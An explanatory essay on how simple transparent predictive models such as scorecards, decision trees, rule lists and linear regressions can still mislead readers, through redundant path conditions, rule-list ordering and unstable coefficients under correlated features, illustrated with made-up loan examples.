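# How simple transparent models can still mislead their readers

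## What simple transparent models are and what is claimed for them

A predictive model takes facts about a case (its features) and estimates something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will default or whether a patient has a disease. Some models are small enough to read. A doctor can add up a screening score on paper, and a loan officer can follow a short list of rules from top to bottom. A simple transparent model has a formula or rule structure that is fully open to inspection and that people are meant to read. Its opposite is a black box, a model whose working is secret or too complex for a person to follow.

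In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, dates readable models at least to the Burgess parole model of 1928, which gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Algorithms can now pick the features and the points from data. Rudin wants models of this kind to replace black boxes wherever a decision can seriously harm someone. Critics accept that a reader can see every part of such a model, but say the reader can still come away believing something false.

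### The model families

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its coefficient or weight, and adds up the results:

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here b is a constant and each w is the weight on one feature. A lender might estimate the expected loss on a loan, in dollars, as 200, plus 150 for each late payment in the past year, minus 2 for each month in the current job. One more late payment adds $150 whatever else is in the file. The philosopher Tim Räz, in *ML interpretability* (2024), counts this among the main reasons people can grasp linear models, since anyone who knows how the function behaves at one point knows how it behaves everywhere. For yes-or-no outcomes, analysts usually use logistic regression, which turns the sum into a probability with an S-shaped curve. The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton reports in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*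 (2016) that the credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason.

A scoring system is a linear model with a few small whole-number weights, which the user adds up to get a total to compare with a threshold. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) includes one that screens for sleep apnea. It gives 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, 2 more for an index of at least 40, and minus 6 for being female. Anyone who scores above 1 may need a test at the clinic. A woman of 63 with hypertension and an index of 27 scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, so she screens positive.

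Good whole-number points are hard to find. The obvious method is to fit an ordinary linear model and round. But if the fitted weights run 5.3, 6.1, 0.31, 0.30, 0.25 and so on down a long tail, rounding leaves 5, 6 and a row of zeros, and the tail taken together may have carried a good deal of the signal. Algorithms such as RiskSLIM search the whole numbers directly instead, for the score that minimizes

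(average loss on the training data) + λ × (number of features used)

where λ is the price of one more feature. Rudin gives a similar formula for rule-based models, in which λ = 0.01 means that an extra rule must cut the error rate on the training data by at least one percentage point to earn its place. Researchers call the smallness that results sparsity.

A decision tree puts each case through a branching series of questions and gives a prediction at the end of each branch, called a leaf. A clinic's tree might first split patients by whether they are over 60, then split the older ones by blood pressure and the younger ones by smoking, with a separate risk estimate at each of the four leaves. Smoking then affects the prediction only for younger patients. Readers of a linear model can generalize from one region to the rest, but Räz points out that a tree's behavior in one region gives no information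 about its behavior elsewhere, so readers have to start from the whole layout.

A rule list is a series of if-then rules which the user tries in order, stopping at the first that fits. Rudin's main example comes from an algorithm called CORELS and predicts arrest within two years of release. It predicts arrest if the person is male and aged 18 to 20; failing that, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses; failing that, if the person has more than three priors. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. In a rule set the order does not matter, and one matching rule is enough for a positive prediction. (All three CORELS rules predict the same thing, so this particular list would work equally well as a set.)

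A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces each weight with a curve:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

The left side is the expected outcome after a transformation g, such as the one logistic regression uses, and each f is a curve for one feature that the reader can plot separately. In a linear model for diabetes, every extra unit of blood glucose must add the same amount to the score, whereas a GAM's glucose curve can stay flat over the normal range and rise beyond it. Linear models are GAMs whose curves are all straight lines. One popular modern version, the explainable boosting machine, builds its curves from many small trees.

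### A loan scorecard

Suppose a lender uses this made-up card for small loans:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Any late payment in the past year | 2 |
| Card balances above 80% of the limit | 1 |
| Under two years at the current address | 1 |
| Decline the application at | 3 or more |

Ana applies for a loan. In the spring she paid one bill late, which adds 2 points. She owes $4,300 on cards with a combined limit of $5,000, or 86% of the limit, which adds 1 point. She has lived at the same address for six years, which adds none. Her total is 3, so the lender declines. If she had owed $3,900, or 78% of the limit, she would have scored 2 and got the loan.

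Three yes-or-no features make eight kinds of applicant, and the lender declines the three that have a late payment and at least one of the other two features. Nobody without a late payment can score more than 2. The card can therefore also be written as a small decision tree (any late payment? if so, high balances? if not, a recent move?) or as a single rule. The score is linear but the decision is not, because high balances always add one point but change the decision only for people who have paid late and have been at their address for two years or more.

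### Rudin's argument

Rudin's first premise is that a readable model need not predict worse than a complicated one, at least for structured data, meaning tables whose columns each mean something by themselves. Rudin calls the common belief to the contrary a myth. The best-known evidence is the comparison with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The three-rule CORELS list uses age, sex and prior offenses, while COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors, yet the two have similar rates of true and false positives on data from Broward County, Florida. In 2018 FICO ran a contest in which it told entrants to build a black box for credit default and explain it afterwards. An additive model won one of the prizes, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between the readable entries and the explained black boxes. In Rudin's own work on failures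 in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while reading the results, finding faults in the data and repairing them brought much larger gains. Rudin also argues more generally that if very many different models predict nearly as well as the best one (a collection called the Rashomon set), some of them are probably simple.

The next premise is that a simple model gives a faithful explanation without a second model, because the reader sees the calculation itself. People who use a black box often add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the black box has made its predictions. Rudin argues that such an explanation cannot match the black box everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the black box.

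People need to be able to catch mistakes that can deny someone a loan or keep them in prison for years, and complicated models make this harder. Rudin imagines clerks who mistype 1% of entries. About 73% of forms with 130 entries would then contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 5% of forms with five entries. Judges also have to combine a risk score with what they know of the case. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this, though they would see it at once on a readable score.

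Rudin therefore proposes that no one should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if there is an interpretable model that performs equally well. A weaker proposal would only require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

The accuracy premise has held up least well. Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that most algorithms perform similarly on tabular data and that it is often difficult even to beat logistic regression. By September 2026, every method in the top ten of TabArena, a benchmark of 51 tabular datasets, was either a highly optimized automated system or a tabular foundation model, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), Prior Labs' technical report on the model in first place. A tabular foundation model is a network trained in advance that predicts on a new table without further training. *Explaining Tabular Foundation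 Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) lists simple models among the methods TabArena tests, including logistic regression and the explainable boosting machine.

Prior Labs' model beat the best method outside its own class on 96% of TabArena's data splits, but that figure doesn't show by how much. The limited evidence on the size of the gap is more favorable to Rudin. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) tested the newer GAMs in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, and Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, read the result as strong evidence against a trade-off. But in their own benchmark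 of 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, they found no stable ranking among the simple models on yes-or-no outcomes, the kind a lender predicts. A lender today should probably expect the best black box to be more accurate, perhaps only slightly, and can learn how much only by trying several simple models on its own data, which is roughly what Rudin's weaker proposal would require.

Some critics reject the premise more broadly. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that many interesting problems have no adequate simple model, and reports the view that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. These objections to Rudin's rule are weaker than they seem, since the rule applies only where a simple model performs as well as an opaque one. But the lack of adequate simple models for many problems does limit how many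 decisions the rule covers.

Rudin and colleagues also concede that more sparsity "does not always equate to more interpretability", because people distrust accounts of complicated matters that look too simple. A lender, for example, might build several small models, one for length of credit, one for history of default and so on, and combine their results instead of using one very short formula. Rudin and colleagues still hold that sparsity is necessary where practitioners must memorize the model, as often happens in healthcare and criminal justice. They accept that extreme sparsity almost always reduces accuracy somewhat, but deny that interpretability in general does.

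### Understanding the model and understanding the world

Lipton distinguishes three senses of "transparent". A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each of its parts (every input, weight and calculation) has a meaning that a person can state. Algorithmic transparency concerns the procedure that fitted the model, and could come, for instance, from a proof that training will settle on a unique solution. Ana's scorecard is simulatable because anyone can redo the sum, and decomposable because each line is in plain English. Whether it is algorithmically transparent depends on how the lender arrived at the points, which the card doesn't show.

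In practice, a model can have some of these three properties without the others. A linear model with thousands of features is still algorithmically transparent but no longer simulatable. If its features come from elaborate preprocessing, it isn't decomposable either. Lipton notes that linear models often need such features to match the performance of neural networks, which can work on nearly raw data. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule systems and trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a compact neural network may be more transparent than a large tree. Räz accepts most of this but treats interpretability as a matter of degree. Any model gets harder to grasp as it grows, but small ones are still easy to grasp.

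Lipton also worries about weights that look intuitive. A model of flu risk, for example, may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. Räz agrees that this is a real problem but sets it aside by drawing a distinction that matters a good deal for Rudin's argument. Understanding *of* a model means grasping the function it computes, while understanding *with* a model means using it to learn about whatever the data came from. A reader can know the flu model's formula, and so understand the model very well, while being wrong about how vaccination affects flu risk.

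Rudin's faithfulness premise is only about the model. Rudin says that "explanation" in this field refers to how a model works, not how the world works. But people usually read a scorecard to find out who is likely to default, why, or what an applicant should do about it.

### What it means to mislead

A simple transparent model misleads when everything it shows is true of the model but the reader still infers something false about the model's behavior, the world, or the effect of an action. A model with a misprinted weight does not count as misleading in this sense, because what it shows is wrong.

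Readers can misunderstand how even a three-line card behaves. The lender never turns anyone down for high balances and a recent move alone, because without a late payment they add up to only 2 points, but a reader who sees a point for each may conclude that it does. Working through the eight cases corrects this mistake, but readers lose track when a tree has hundreds of leaves and cannot check it the same way. Careful arithmetic does not prevent a second mistake. The card shows how each kind of applicant is treated but not how those kinds are distributed among groups, and permitted features can stand in for a forbidden one. A reader who sees no line for race may therefore wrongly infer that the card's decisions carry no information about race.

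Readers can make mistakes about the world when they take the card as a list of findings. They may conclude that people who have just moved default more often, because the card gives a point for a short stay at an address, or that income has no bearing on default, because the card leaves it out. Neither conclusion follows. When features overlap, a small change in the data can shift weight from one to another or reverse a weight's sign, and a card with different lines might have predicted just as well. A feature can even get its weight by cancelling noise in another feature, without being related to the outcome.

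Ana can correctly read from the scorecard that paying her balances down to $3,900 would have got her the loan. She and the lender may also infer that paying them down would make her a safer borrower, and the lender may start advising customers to do it. That inference is about cause and effect, but the weights only record which applicants tended to default in the past. If Ana borrows $400 from her brother to pay off part of her credit card debt, her score improves but her total debt stays the same.

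## When trees and rule sets become too large or too wordy to follow

Anyone can check the whole loan card in a few minutes, because it sorts applicants into only eight kinds. Larger models soon become too big to check this way. A decision tree that asks ten yes-or-no questions on every branch has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves. A loan officer still needs only ten answers to find out what happens to one applicant. But to find out whether the tree ever turns down someone who has never paid late, the officer has to check every leaf that such an applicant could reach, and there may be hundreds.

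Lipton notes that a tree's total size can grow much faster than the time a person needs to run one case through it, and suggests treating simulatability as two kinds, one based on size and the other on that time. Each new level of questions adds one step to a prediction but doubles the number of leaves. Ana only needs to follow her own path to check that the lender applied the tree to her correctly. A regulator who wants to know how the lender treats people in general needs to understand the whole tree, and so does a developer looking for mistakes in it. Catching mistakes was one of Rudin's main reasons for wanting readable models.

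In a rule list, a single line can already mislead. Suppose the twelfth rule tells the lender to decline anyone who rents and has two or more credit cards. The rule applies only to people who did not match any of the first eleven, so its real condition is:

(not rule 1) and (not rule 2) and … and (not rule 11) and rents and has two or more cards

The twelfth rule in an ordered list applies only to applicants who match none of the first eleven. If each earlier rule has two conditions, an applicant can avoid matching it by failing either one, so there are up to 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations of failed conditions that lead to the twelfth rule. A clerk who works down from the top doesn't need to consider them. But someone who reads only the twelfth rule, as a statement about all renters with several cards, will get some of those renters wrong, because an earlier rule may have approved them.

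Each rule in a rule set can stand alone, but rules that predict different outcomes can conflict. An applicant with a guarantor and an unpaid court judgment, for example, might match one rule for approval and another for refusal. Another applicant might match no rule at all. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) report in *No silver bullet* that one well-known method for limiting such conflicts checked only the cases in its dataset, so new cases could still match two contradictory rules. They knew of no method that guarantees exactly one answer for every possible case. A developer can add a default rule for the gaps and a tie-break for the conflicts, but the reader then has to apply those as well.

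### Lipton's comparison with neural networks

Lipton gives no experiment to support the claim that a compact neural network may be more transparent than a large tree, but we can compare their sizes by counting. In a neural network, each unit adds up weighted inputs and passes the sum through a curve, and later units do the same with the results. A network with ten yes-or-no inputs, three intermediate units and one output has 37 adjustable numbers (30 weights and 3 constants for the intermediate units, then 3 weights and 1 constant for the output). A full tree on the same inputs has 1,023 questions and 1,024 leaves, so Lipton is right about total size.

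The tree does better than the network on the other tests. A person can get a prediction from the tree by looking up ten answers, whereas the network requires adding as many as thirty weights, putting three sums through a curve and combining the results. Each question in the tree also has a plain meaning, such as whether diastolic blood pressure is over 150, while the intermediate units of a network usually have none. The index card wouldn't help the manager much, because learning whether the network ever turns down someone who has never paid late would probably mean trying combinations of inputs with the network too. Lipton's comparison is a good reason not to call a model transparent just because it is a tree, but it does little to justify preferring the network.

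### What slows readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, measured how different kinds of complexity affect people who read rule sets. They recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, with 150 in each of six experiments. The rules concerned imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. In three experiments the rules matched the aliens' symptoms to drugs, and in the other three they matched situations, such as weekends, to foods.

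Participants answered three types of question. For simulation questions, they worked out what the rules recommended for a particular alien. For verification questions, they checked whether a suggested drug or food fitted the rules. For counterfactual questions, they judged whether replacing one of the alien's features with another would change whether the suggestion fitted. The researchers told everyone to put accuracy first and speed second, and analyzed response times only for correct answers.

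The researchers varied the length of the rule set (2, 5 or 10 rules), the number of terms in each rule's output (2 or 5), and the number of times the alien's features came up in the rules (2 to 5). They also varied the number of intermediate concepts from one to five. An intermediate concept is a combination of features that the rules use as a unit. The researchers sometimes gave it a name and defined it on a separate line, and sometimes just spelled it out inside the rule. Their regressions give these average costs in time:

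| Added complexity | Extra seconds (drugs) | Extra seconds (foods) |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in the output | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more intermediate concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more repetition of the alien's features | 1.9 | 0.9 |

New concepts slowed people by a statistically significant amount in both settings, length did so in only one, and repetition in neither. People answered about 13 seconds faster in the drug setting, and 8 seconds faster in the food setting, when the rules spelled the concept out in place, although Lage and colleagues had expected named concepts to help. They also point out that designers of rule-set algorithms had focused on reducing overlap between rules, which amounts to reducing repetition, the kind of complexity that mattered least here.

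None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy, but the type of question did. In the experiments on length, the odds of a correct answer to a counterfactual question were about a quarter of the odds for a simulation question in the drug setting, and less than a fifth in the food setting. People also took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer the counterfactual questions. Ana asks a counterfactual question when she wonders whether she would have got the loan if she had owed less.

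Larger rule sets may still cause errors, even though accuracy stayed flat in this study. The longest rule set had ten rules, and people could keep their accuracy up by taking more time, which becomes impractical with hundreds of rules. The researchers also excluded everyone who failed to get a full set of three practice questions right in two attempts, along with six people who took more than five minutes over a single question, which left 367 of the 900 recruits. The results therefore describe people who were already fairly good at reading rules. Lage and colleagues suggest that so many failed because the tasks suited experts better than laypeople. A trained doctor might well do better, but most people who receive a loan decision have no such training.

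### Conditions that play no part in the decision

A tree can also mislead when it is small enough to read at a glance. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has collateral or a guarantor, and writes this policy as a tree whose first question is about collateral. The lender approves applicants with collateral without asking anything else. It asks the others whether they have a guarantor and approves those who do.

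Ben has a guarantor but no collateral, so his path reads "no collateral, guarantor, approve". If the lender copies the path into a letter, Ben will read that he got the loan because he has a guarantor and lacks collateral. The lack of collateral played no part in the approval and is on his path only because the tree checks collateral first. Ben might reasonably conclude that collateral would have counted against him, and not mention it the next time he applies. If the tree checked for a guarantor first, Ben's path would list only the guarantor, but an applicant who had only collateral would get a letter giving the lack of a guarantor as a reason for approval.

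Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, give an exact account of what is wrong with Ben's path. Let v be Ben's features, κ the function that turns features into a prediction, and X some set of features. X is sufficient for Ben's prediction if:

for every possible case x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for each i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v)

A set of features X is sufficient if anyone who matches Ben on those features gets the same prediction, whatever their other features are. X is an abductive explanation if it is sufficient but would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. Ben's only abductive explanation is his guarantor. A path is redundant if you can remove at least one of its features and the remaining conditions still guarantee the prediction.

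The tree version of the loan card (late payment, then high balances, then a recent move) has the same fault. Someone who has paid late, has low balances and has just moved is refused, and the path to that refusal includes all three answers. But the late payment and the recent move make 3 points by themselves, and low balances are no reason to refuse anyone. Someone who has paid late but has low balances and a settled address is approved, and that path includes the late payment, which is no reason to approve anyone. Two of the tree's four paths therefore contain a redundant answer.

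Reordering the questions doesn't help. A refusal has two minimal reasons, a late payment with high balances and a late payment with a recent move. These overlap because some applicants have all three features. A tree sends each applicant to exactly one leaf, so at least one path to a refusal needs an extra condition. Izza and colleagues prove that, in general, a tree is free of redundancy only if every path is already a minimal reason for its prediction. They argue that this is true only of a very restricted class of functions, which algorithms are unlikely to learn in practice.

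They also prove that there is no limit to how redundant a path can get. Suppose the lender accepts m different grounds for a loan, any one of which is enough. Whatever the first question is, a yes leads straight to approval, and a no leaves the same problem with m − 1 grounds. The same is true of each later question. Every tree that gets all cases right must therefore contain a path on which the first m − 1 answers are no and the last is yes, though that yes alone would have been enough for approval. If the lender accepts 20 grounds, the applicant on this path gets one real reason and 19 irrelevant ones. The argument doesn't depend on the order of the questions, so it applies even to the smallest possible tree.

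The path is a correct record of how the computer got to the leaf, and anyone who meets all its conditions will get that prediction. The reader's mistake is to assume that every condition contributed, which is natural when the path is the only explanation given. Izza and colleagues worry that a doctor who reads a long path may pay too little attention to the symptoms that matter for the diagnosis. They conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means having short explanations. A reader who wants reasons needs the shorter version, but one who wants to check the lender's procedure needs the full path.

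Some of the strongest advocates of simple models acknowledge the problem. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, which Rudin co-wrote, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) say that trees "can be misleading" because each tree comes with a particular order of evaluation, even when another order would be equally justified. This order can mislead readers who assume that the first question is the most important. It also causes trouble when information is missing. If a clerk knows that Ben has a guarantor but has no record of his collateral, the clerk gets stuck at the first question of the lender's tree, even though the tree's final answer is certain.

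### How common redundant paths are

Izza and colleagues looked for redundancy in decision trees learned from 67 public datasets. They used two learning programs, Interpretable AI and an older one called ITI. Interpretable AI's makers designed it to produce interpretable trees, and the researchers limited its trees to six levels of questions. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees were redundant, compared with 46.9% in the ITI trees.

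Individual trees vary widely around these averages. In the Interpretable AI tree for a lending dataset, 73% of the 23 paths were redundant, and on average a quarter of the features on those paths were unnecessary. In a tree for handwritten digits, none of the 61 paths was redundant. The researchers report that redundant paths cover 20.1% of the feature space in the Interpretable AI trees and 37.7% in the ITI trees. Those figures give every possible combination of features the same weight, including combinations that no real applicant has, so they don't measure how many people would receive an explanation with unnecessary features.

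Deep trees produced the most extreme cases. One ITI tree for a thyroid dataset had a path with 40 tests, but five or six features were enough to guarantee its prediction. The counts aren't quite comparable because ITI often tests the same feature more than once along a path, with different cut-offs, but a doctor would still much prefer the shorter explanation.

Redundancy also turns up in trees that people wrote or chose as clear examples. Izza and colleagues checked trees from textbooks and surveys going back to the early days of tree learning and found redundancy in most of them. One textbook tree predicts whether someone will read or skip a post in an online discussion. The user skips long posts, reads short ones that start a new thread, and reads short follow-ups only if the author is known. The path for a short follow-up by a known author has three conditions, but the follow-up condition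 is redundant because this user reads any short post by a known author.

Several algorithms now search for the tree with the best balance between accuracy and size, but the trees they find can still include unnecessary tests. In the published examples of these optimal sparse trees that Izza and colleagues examined, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant in this way. These examples were illustrations from research papers, so the figures don't show that optimal trees are worse than others. One eight-leaf tree classifies finished games of tic-tac-toe. Its longest path tests five squares and applies to games with an X in the bottom-right and top-right corners but not in the center or the other two corners. The two corners with an X guarantee the prediction, so the other three squares are irrelevant.

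Another sparse tree predicts that a 20-year-old with two prior offenses and no juvenile crimes will reoffend. All three facts are on the path to that prediction, but the age and number of prior offenses are enough to determine it. A judge who read the path as a list of reasons would take the absence of juvenile crimes as a reason to think this person dangerous.

### Rule lists

Readers of a rule list have to do more work to find the real reasons for a decision. In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev describe a procedure that a careful person could carry out by hand. The person writes down the conditions of the rule that applied, then goes back through the earlier rules that would have given a different answer and writes down the first condition that the case failed in each. The resulting explanation is correct in that it guarantees the prediction, but it often contains more than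 it needs.

Consider this made-up list:

1. If the applicant has an unpaid court judgment, decline.
2. If the applicant is self-employed and has a guarantor, approve.
3. If the applicant is self-employed, decline.
4. Otherwise, approve.

Carla is self-employed, has a guarantor and has no court judgment against her. The second rule applies, so the procedure gives no judgment, self-employment and a guarantor as the reasons for her approval. Self-employment never helps anyone on this list, and it hurts applicants who have no guarantor, but Carla might well conclude from these reasons that the lender favors self-employed people. If she had a salaried job, neither the second nor the third rule would have applied, and she would have got her loan under the fourth. Her guarantor and clean record are enough for approval. To see this, she has to read the rules both before and after the one that applied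 to her, and few people would think of reading the later ones.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev applied the procedure to lists from the well-known CN2 algorithm and to the paths of decision trees, using a program to remove whatever conditions it could. In both cases they worked with the actual entries in each dataset, which avoids combinations that nobody has. On the worst datasets, about 50% of the conditions in an average explanation were unnecessary for the lists and about 60% for the Interpretable AI trees, and the share was higher still for the ITI trees. But for many datasets, at least some of the explanations had no redundancy. They also examined a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease, whose longest paths have 19 tests. They worked through one of these paths by hand and found that at least 10 of its 19 conditions were unnecessary.

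Applicants who have been refused usually care more about what would have to change. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev call this a "why not" question and prove that it can be very hard to answer for rule lists. To change a prediction, a person has to find features that satisfy a rule with a different outcome and fail every earlier rule that would prevent that rule from applying. The proof turns any satisfiability problem, a standard type of logic puzzle, into a rule list, so that finding such features solves the puzzle. Even deciding whether any change of features would work is therefore NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case as the list grows.

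The proof concerns the hardest lists of each size, so it has little bearing on a list of four rules. Carla could work out by trial and error what would lose her the loan. But the proof does mean that someone who can read every rule may still be unable to answer the question a refused applicant is most likely to ask. In the experiments by Lage and colleagues, participants also had the most trouble with questions about changes, on rule sets of ten lines or fewer.

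### Shorter explanations for single decisions

Advocates of simple models can reply that few people need to understand a whole model. Ana wants to know about her own application, and the explanation of one decision can be short even when the model is large. The measurements by Izza and colleagues support this. Their largest tree had 9,969 nodes (questions and leaves together) and was 60 levels deep, too large for anyone to read through. Yet nine features were enough to explain the prediction from one of its paths, which had 48 tests. In a smaller tree with 177 nodes, they reduced paths of ten tests to explanations of two to four features.

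Short explanations also have a problem, because one path can have many of them. For two of the ten-test paths, Izza and colleagues found 39 different abductive explanations each. All of them are correct, and whoever writes the letter to the applicant can choose among them.

The choice of explanation matters even on the loan card. Suppose Dan has a late payment, high balances and a recent move, which total 4 points. His refusal has two abductive explanations, the late payment with the high balances and the late payment with the recent move. If the lender sends him only the first, the letter is true and contains nothing redundant. But when Dan pays down his cards and applies again, the lender refuses him again, because the late payment and the move still total 3 points.

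Dan needed a contrastive explanation, a minimal set of features whose change would reverse the decision. He also has two of these. He can wait until the late payment is more than a year old, or he can both lower his balances and stay at his address until he has been there for two years. Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive one, and anyone who has all the explanations of one kind can work out all those of the other. A single abductive explanation isn't enough for that. Lenders who rely on short explanations for each decision should say which question the explanation answers and whether there are other explanations.

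### Removing what isn't needed

For trees, at least, computers can remove redundant conditions quickly. Izza and colleagues describe a method that drops a path's features one at a time. After each deletion, the program walks through the tree to check whether the remaining conditions could lead to a leaf with a different prediction. If so, it puts the feature back. On Ben's path, it first drops the collateral condition and leaves it out, because everyone with a guarantor still gets approval. Dropping the guarantor condition as well would make a refusal possible, so the program restores it.

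For each path, the time this takes grows at most in proportion to the size of the tree multiplied by the number of features. Cleaning up a whole Interpretable AI tree took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 70 seconds to learn one. The method produces one minimal explanation, but not always the one with the fewest features, which is much harder to find.

McTavish and colleagues go further by rewriting the whole tree. Their program collects all the paths that lead to the same prediction, joins them with "or", and simplifies the result until no unnecessary condition is left. The lender's tree becomes "approve if collateral or guarantor", whichever question came first. The loan card becomes "decline if late payment and high balances, or late payment and recent move". The new formula no longer shows an arbitrary order of questions, and the clerk with no record of Ben's collateral can approve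 him at once. The shortest formula can cover every case without stating every minimal reason, so they also offer a longer version that lists them all.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, object to the way McTavish and colleagues simplify trees. The method uses an algorithm from the 1950s, and they show that its running time and memory use grow exponentially for some trees. They prove that other algorithms can do the same jobs in polynomial time: finding explanations without redundant conditions, predicting with missing information, and checking whether two trees always agree. On trees built to trigger the worst case, these algorithms were orders of magnitude faster. The difference matters for large trees, but McTavish and colleagues had already pointed out that their method is efficient for trees with few leaves, which are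 the trees they want people to use.

The two groups therefore disagree less than it seems. Both accept that the path through a tree is a poor explanation as it stands, and both have programs that improve it. Marques-Silva (2026) nevertheless writes in *Trustable Explainable AI* that proposals to replace complex models with interpretable ones have been "largely discredited", which is a stronger claim than the evidence on redundancy supports. *No silver bullet* grants that there are good reasons to use trees and rule lists, including that programs can compute exact explanations for them efficiently in practice. This is much harder for neural networks. Marques-Silva reports that researchers first computed plain abductive explanations for neural networks in 2019 and have made no observable progress since.

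For many trees and rule lists, a person needs a program to find the actual reasons for a decision. This somewhat weakens Rudin's case for simple models, which rested partly on a person being able to get a faithful explanation just by reading the model. The program's explanation is still better than the approximate explanations of black boxes that Rudin objected to, because the shortened path provably guarantees the tree's prediction. But that guarantee depends on the program working correctly, and Marques-Silva notes that publicly available programs of this kind can have bugs. With a small tree, a reader can check the program's answer by hand, as anyone can for Ben or Dan.

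Removing redundant conditions helps much less when someone wants to understand a large tree as a whole. A tree with 1,024 leaves may still take hundreds of lines when rewritten as a formula. A program can check almost instantly whether the tree ever turns down someone who has never paid late. If it does, the program can also show the manager a leaf where this happens, and the manager can check that leaf in ten steps. If it never does, the manager has to trust the program or go through the leaves.

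## Why correlated features make coefficients unstable

A linear model has no branches to get lost in. Each feature has one coefficient, which gives the change in the prediction when that feature goes up by one and the others stay the same, like the $150 for each late payment in the lender's formula. In symbols, the coefficient on feature j is

wⱼ = f(x₁, …, xⱼ + 1, …, xₙ) − f(x₁, …, xⱼ, …, xₙ)

A coefficient in a lender's model is the change in the prediction when one feature increases by one unit and the rest stay fixed. Most readers want to learn something about borrowers from it, and for that the lender needs data on people who differ in that feature and match on the rest. When two features rise and fall together, the data will include few such people.

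Suppose the two features are an applicant's total card balance and the minimum monthly payment on those cards. People who owe more usually have to pay more each month. The fitting procedure has to estimate the weight on the payment by comparing people who owe about the same but have different minimums. Only a few people have card terms unusual enough for that comparison, so the weight depends heavily on how their loans happened to turn out.

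A coefficient can be read with the other inputs held constant even when the inputs are correlated, because the arithmetic still holds, but correlation reduces the evidence behind the number. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) therefore go slightly too far in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* when they say that this reading assumes uncorrelated inputs.

### How much correlation costs

There is a standard formula for the damage, which Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, derive for features that the analyst has standardized (rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). If the analyst drew many samples and fitted the model to each, the variance of the weight on feature j would be

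Var(ŵⱼ) = (σ² / N) × 1 / (1 − Rⱼ²)

Here σ² is the variance in the outcome that the features leave unexplained, so noisier outcomes make every weight less certain. N is the number of cases. Rⱼ² measures how well the other features together predict feature j, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The factor 1/(1 − Rⱼ²), called the variance inflation factor, equals 1 when feature j is unrelated to the others and grows without limit as Rⱼ² approaches 1. When Rⱼ² is exactly 1, the weights have no unique solution. For example, if every card had a minimum payment of 2% of the balance, the lender could shift weight between balance and minimum payment without changing any prediction.

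Suppose the lender has 200 past loans and standardizes both features, which have a correlation of 0.95. The true weights are 0.2 each, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. With only two features, R² is the correlation squared, or 0.9025, which makes the inflation factor about 10.3. Each estimated weight has a variance of 10.3/200 = 0.051 and a standard error (the typical size of its error) of 0.23. Without the correlation, the standard error would be 0.07.

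| | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of each weight | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Chance that a given weight comes out negative | 0.2% | 19% |
| Standard error of the sum of the weights | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Standard error of the difference between them | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The two weights are almost never both negative, so in nearly two samples out of five, the lender gets a formula in which one of two equally strong warning signs appears to make a loan safer. The sum of the weights is close to 0.4 in every sample, but the data don't determine how that total is divided between them.

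Suppose the fit gives coefficients of 0.5 and −0.1 instead of 0.2 and 0.2. Each prediction changes by 0.3 times the gap between the applicant's two standardized features. That gap is usually only about 0.3, so the typical prediction moves by about 0.1, which is hard to detect against noise of 1. The formula therefore predicts well except for the few applicants with unusual card terms. If an applicant's features are 1 apart, the prediction is off by 0.3, and the applicant may be refused because of sampling error.

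Sharma and colleagues found the same instability in a dataset of 21,263 superconducting materials. They predicted the temperature at which each material loses its electrical resistance, using 81 features such as averages of the atomic masses and radii of its elements. They fitted the model to 500 random samples of 810 materials each. For many features, the spread of the weights across samples was at least as large as the average weight. One version of the average atomic radius had an inflation factor of around 10,000, yet a reader who ranked features by the size of their weights would have put it near the top.

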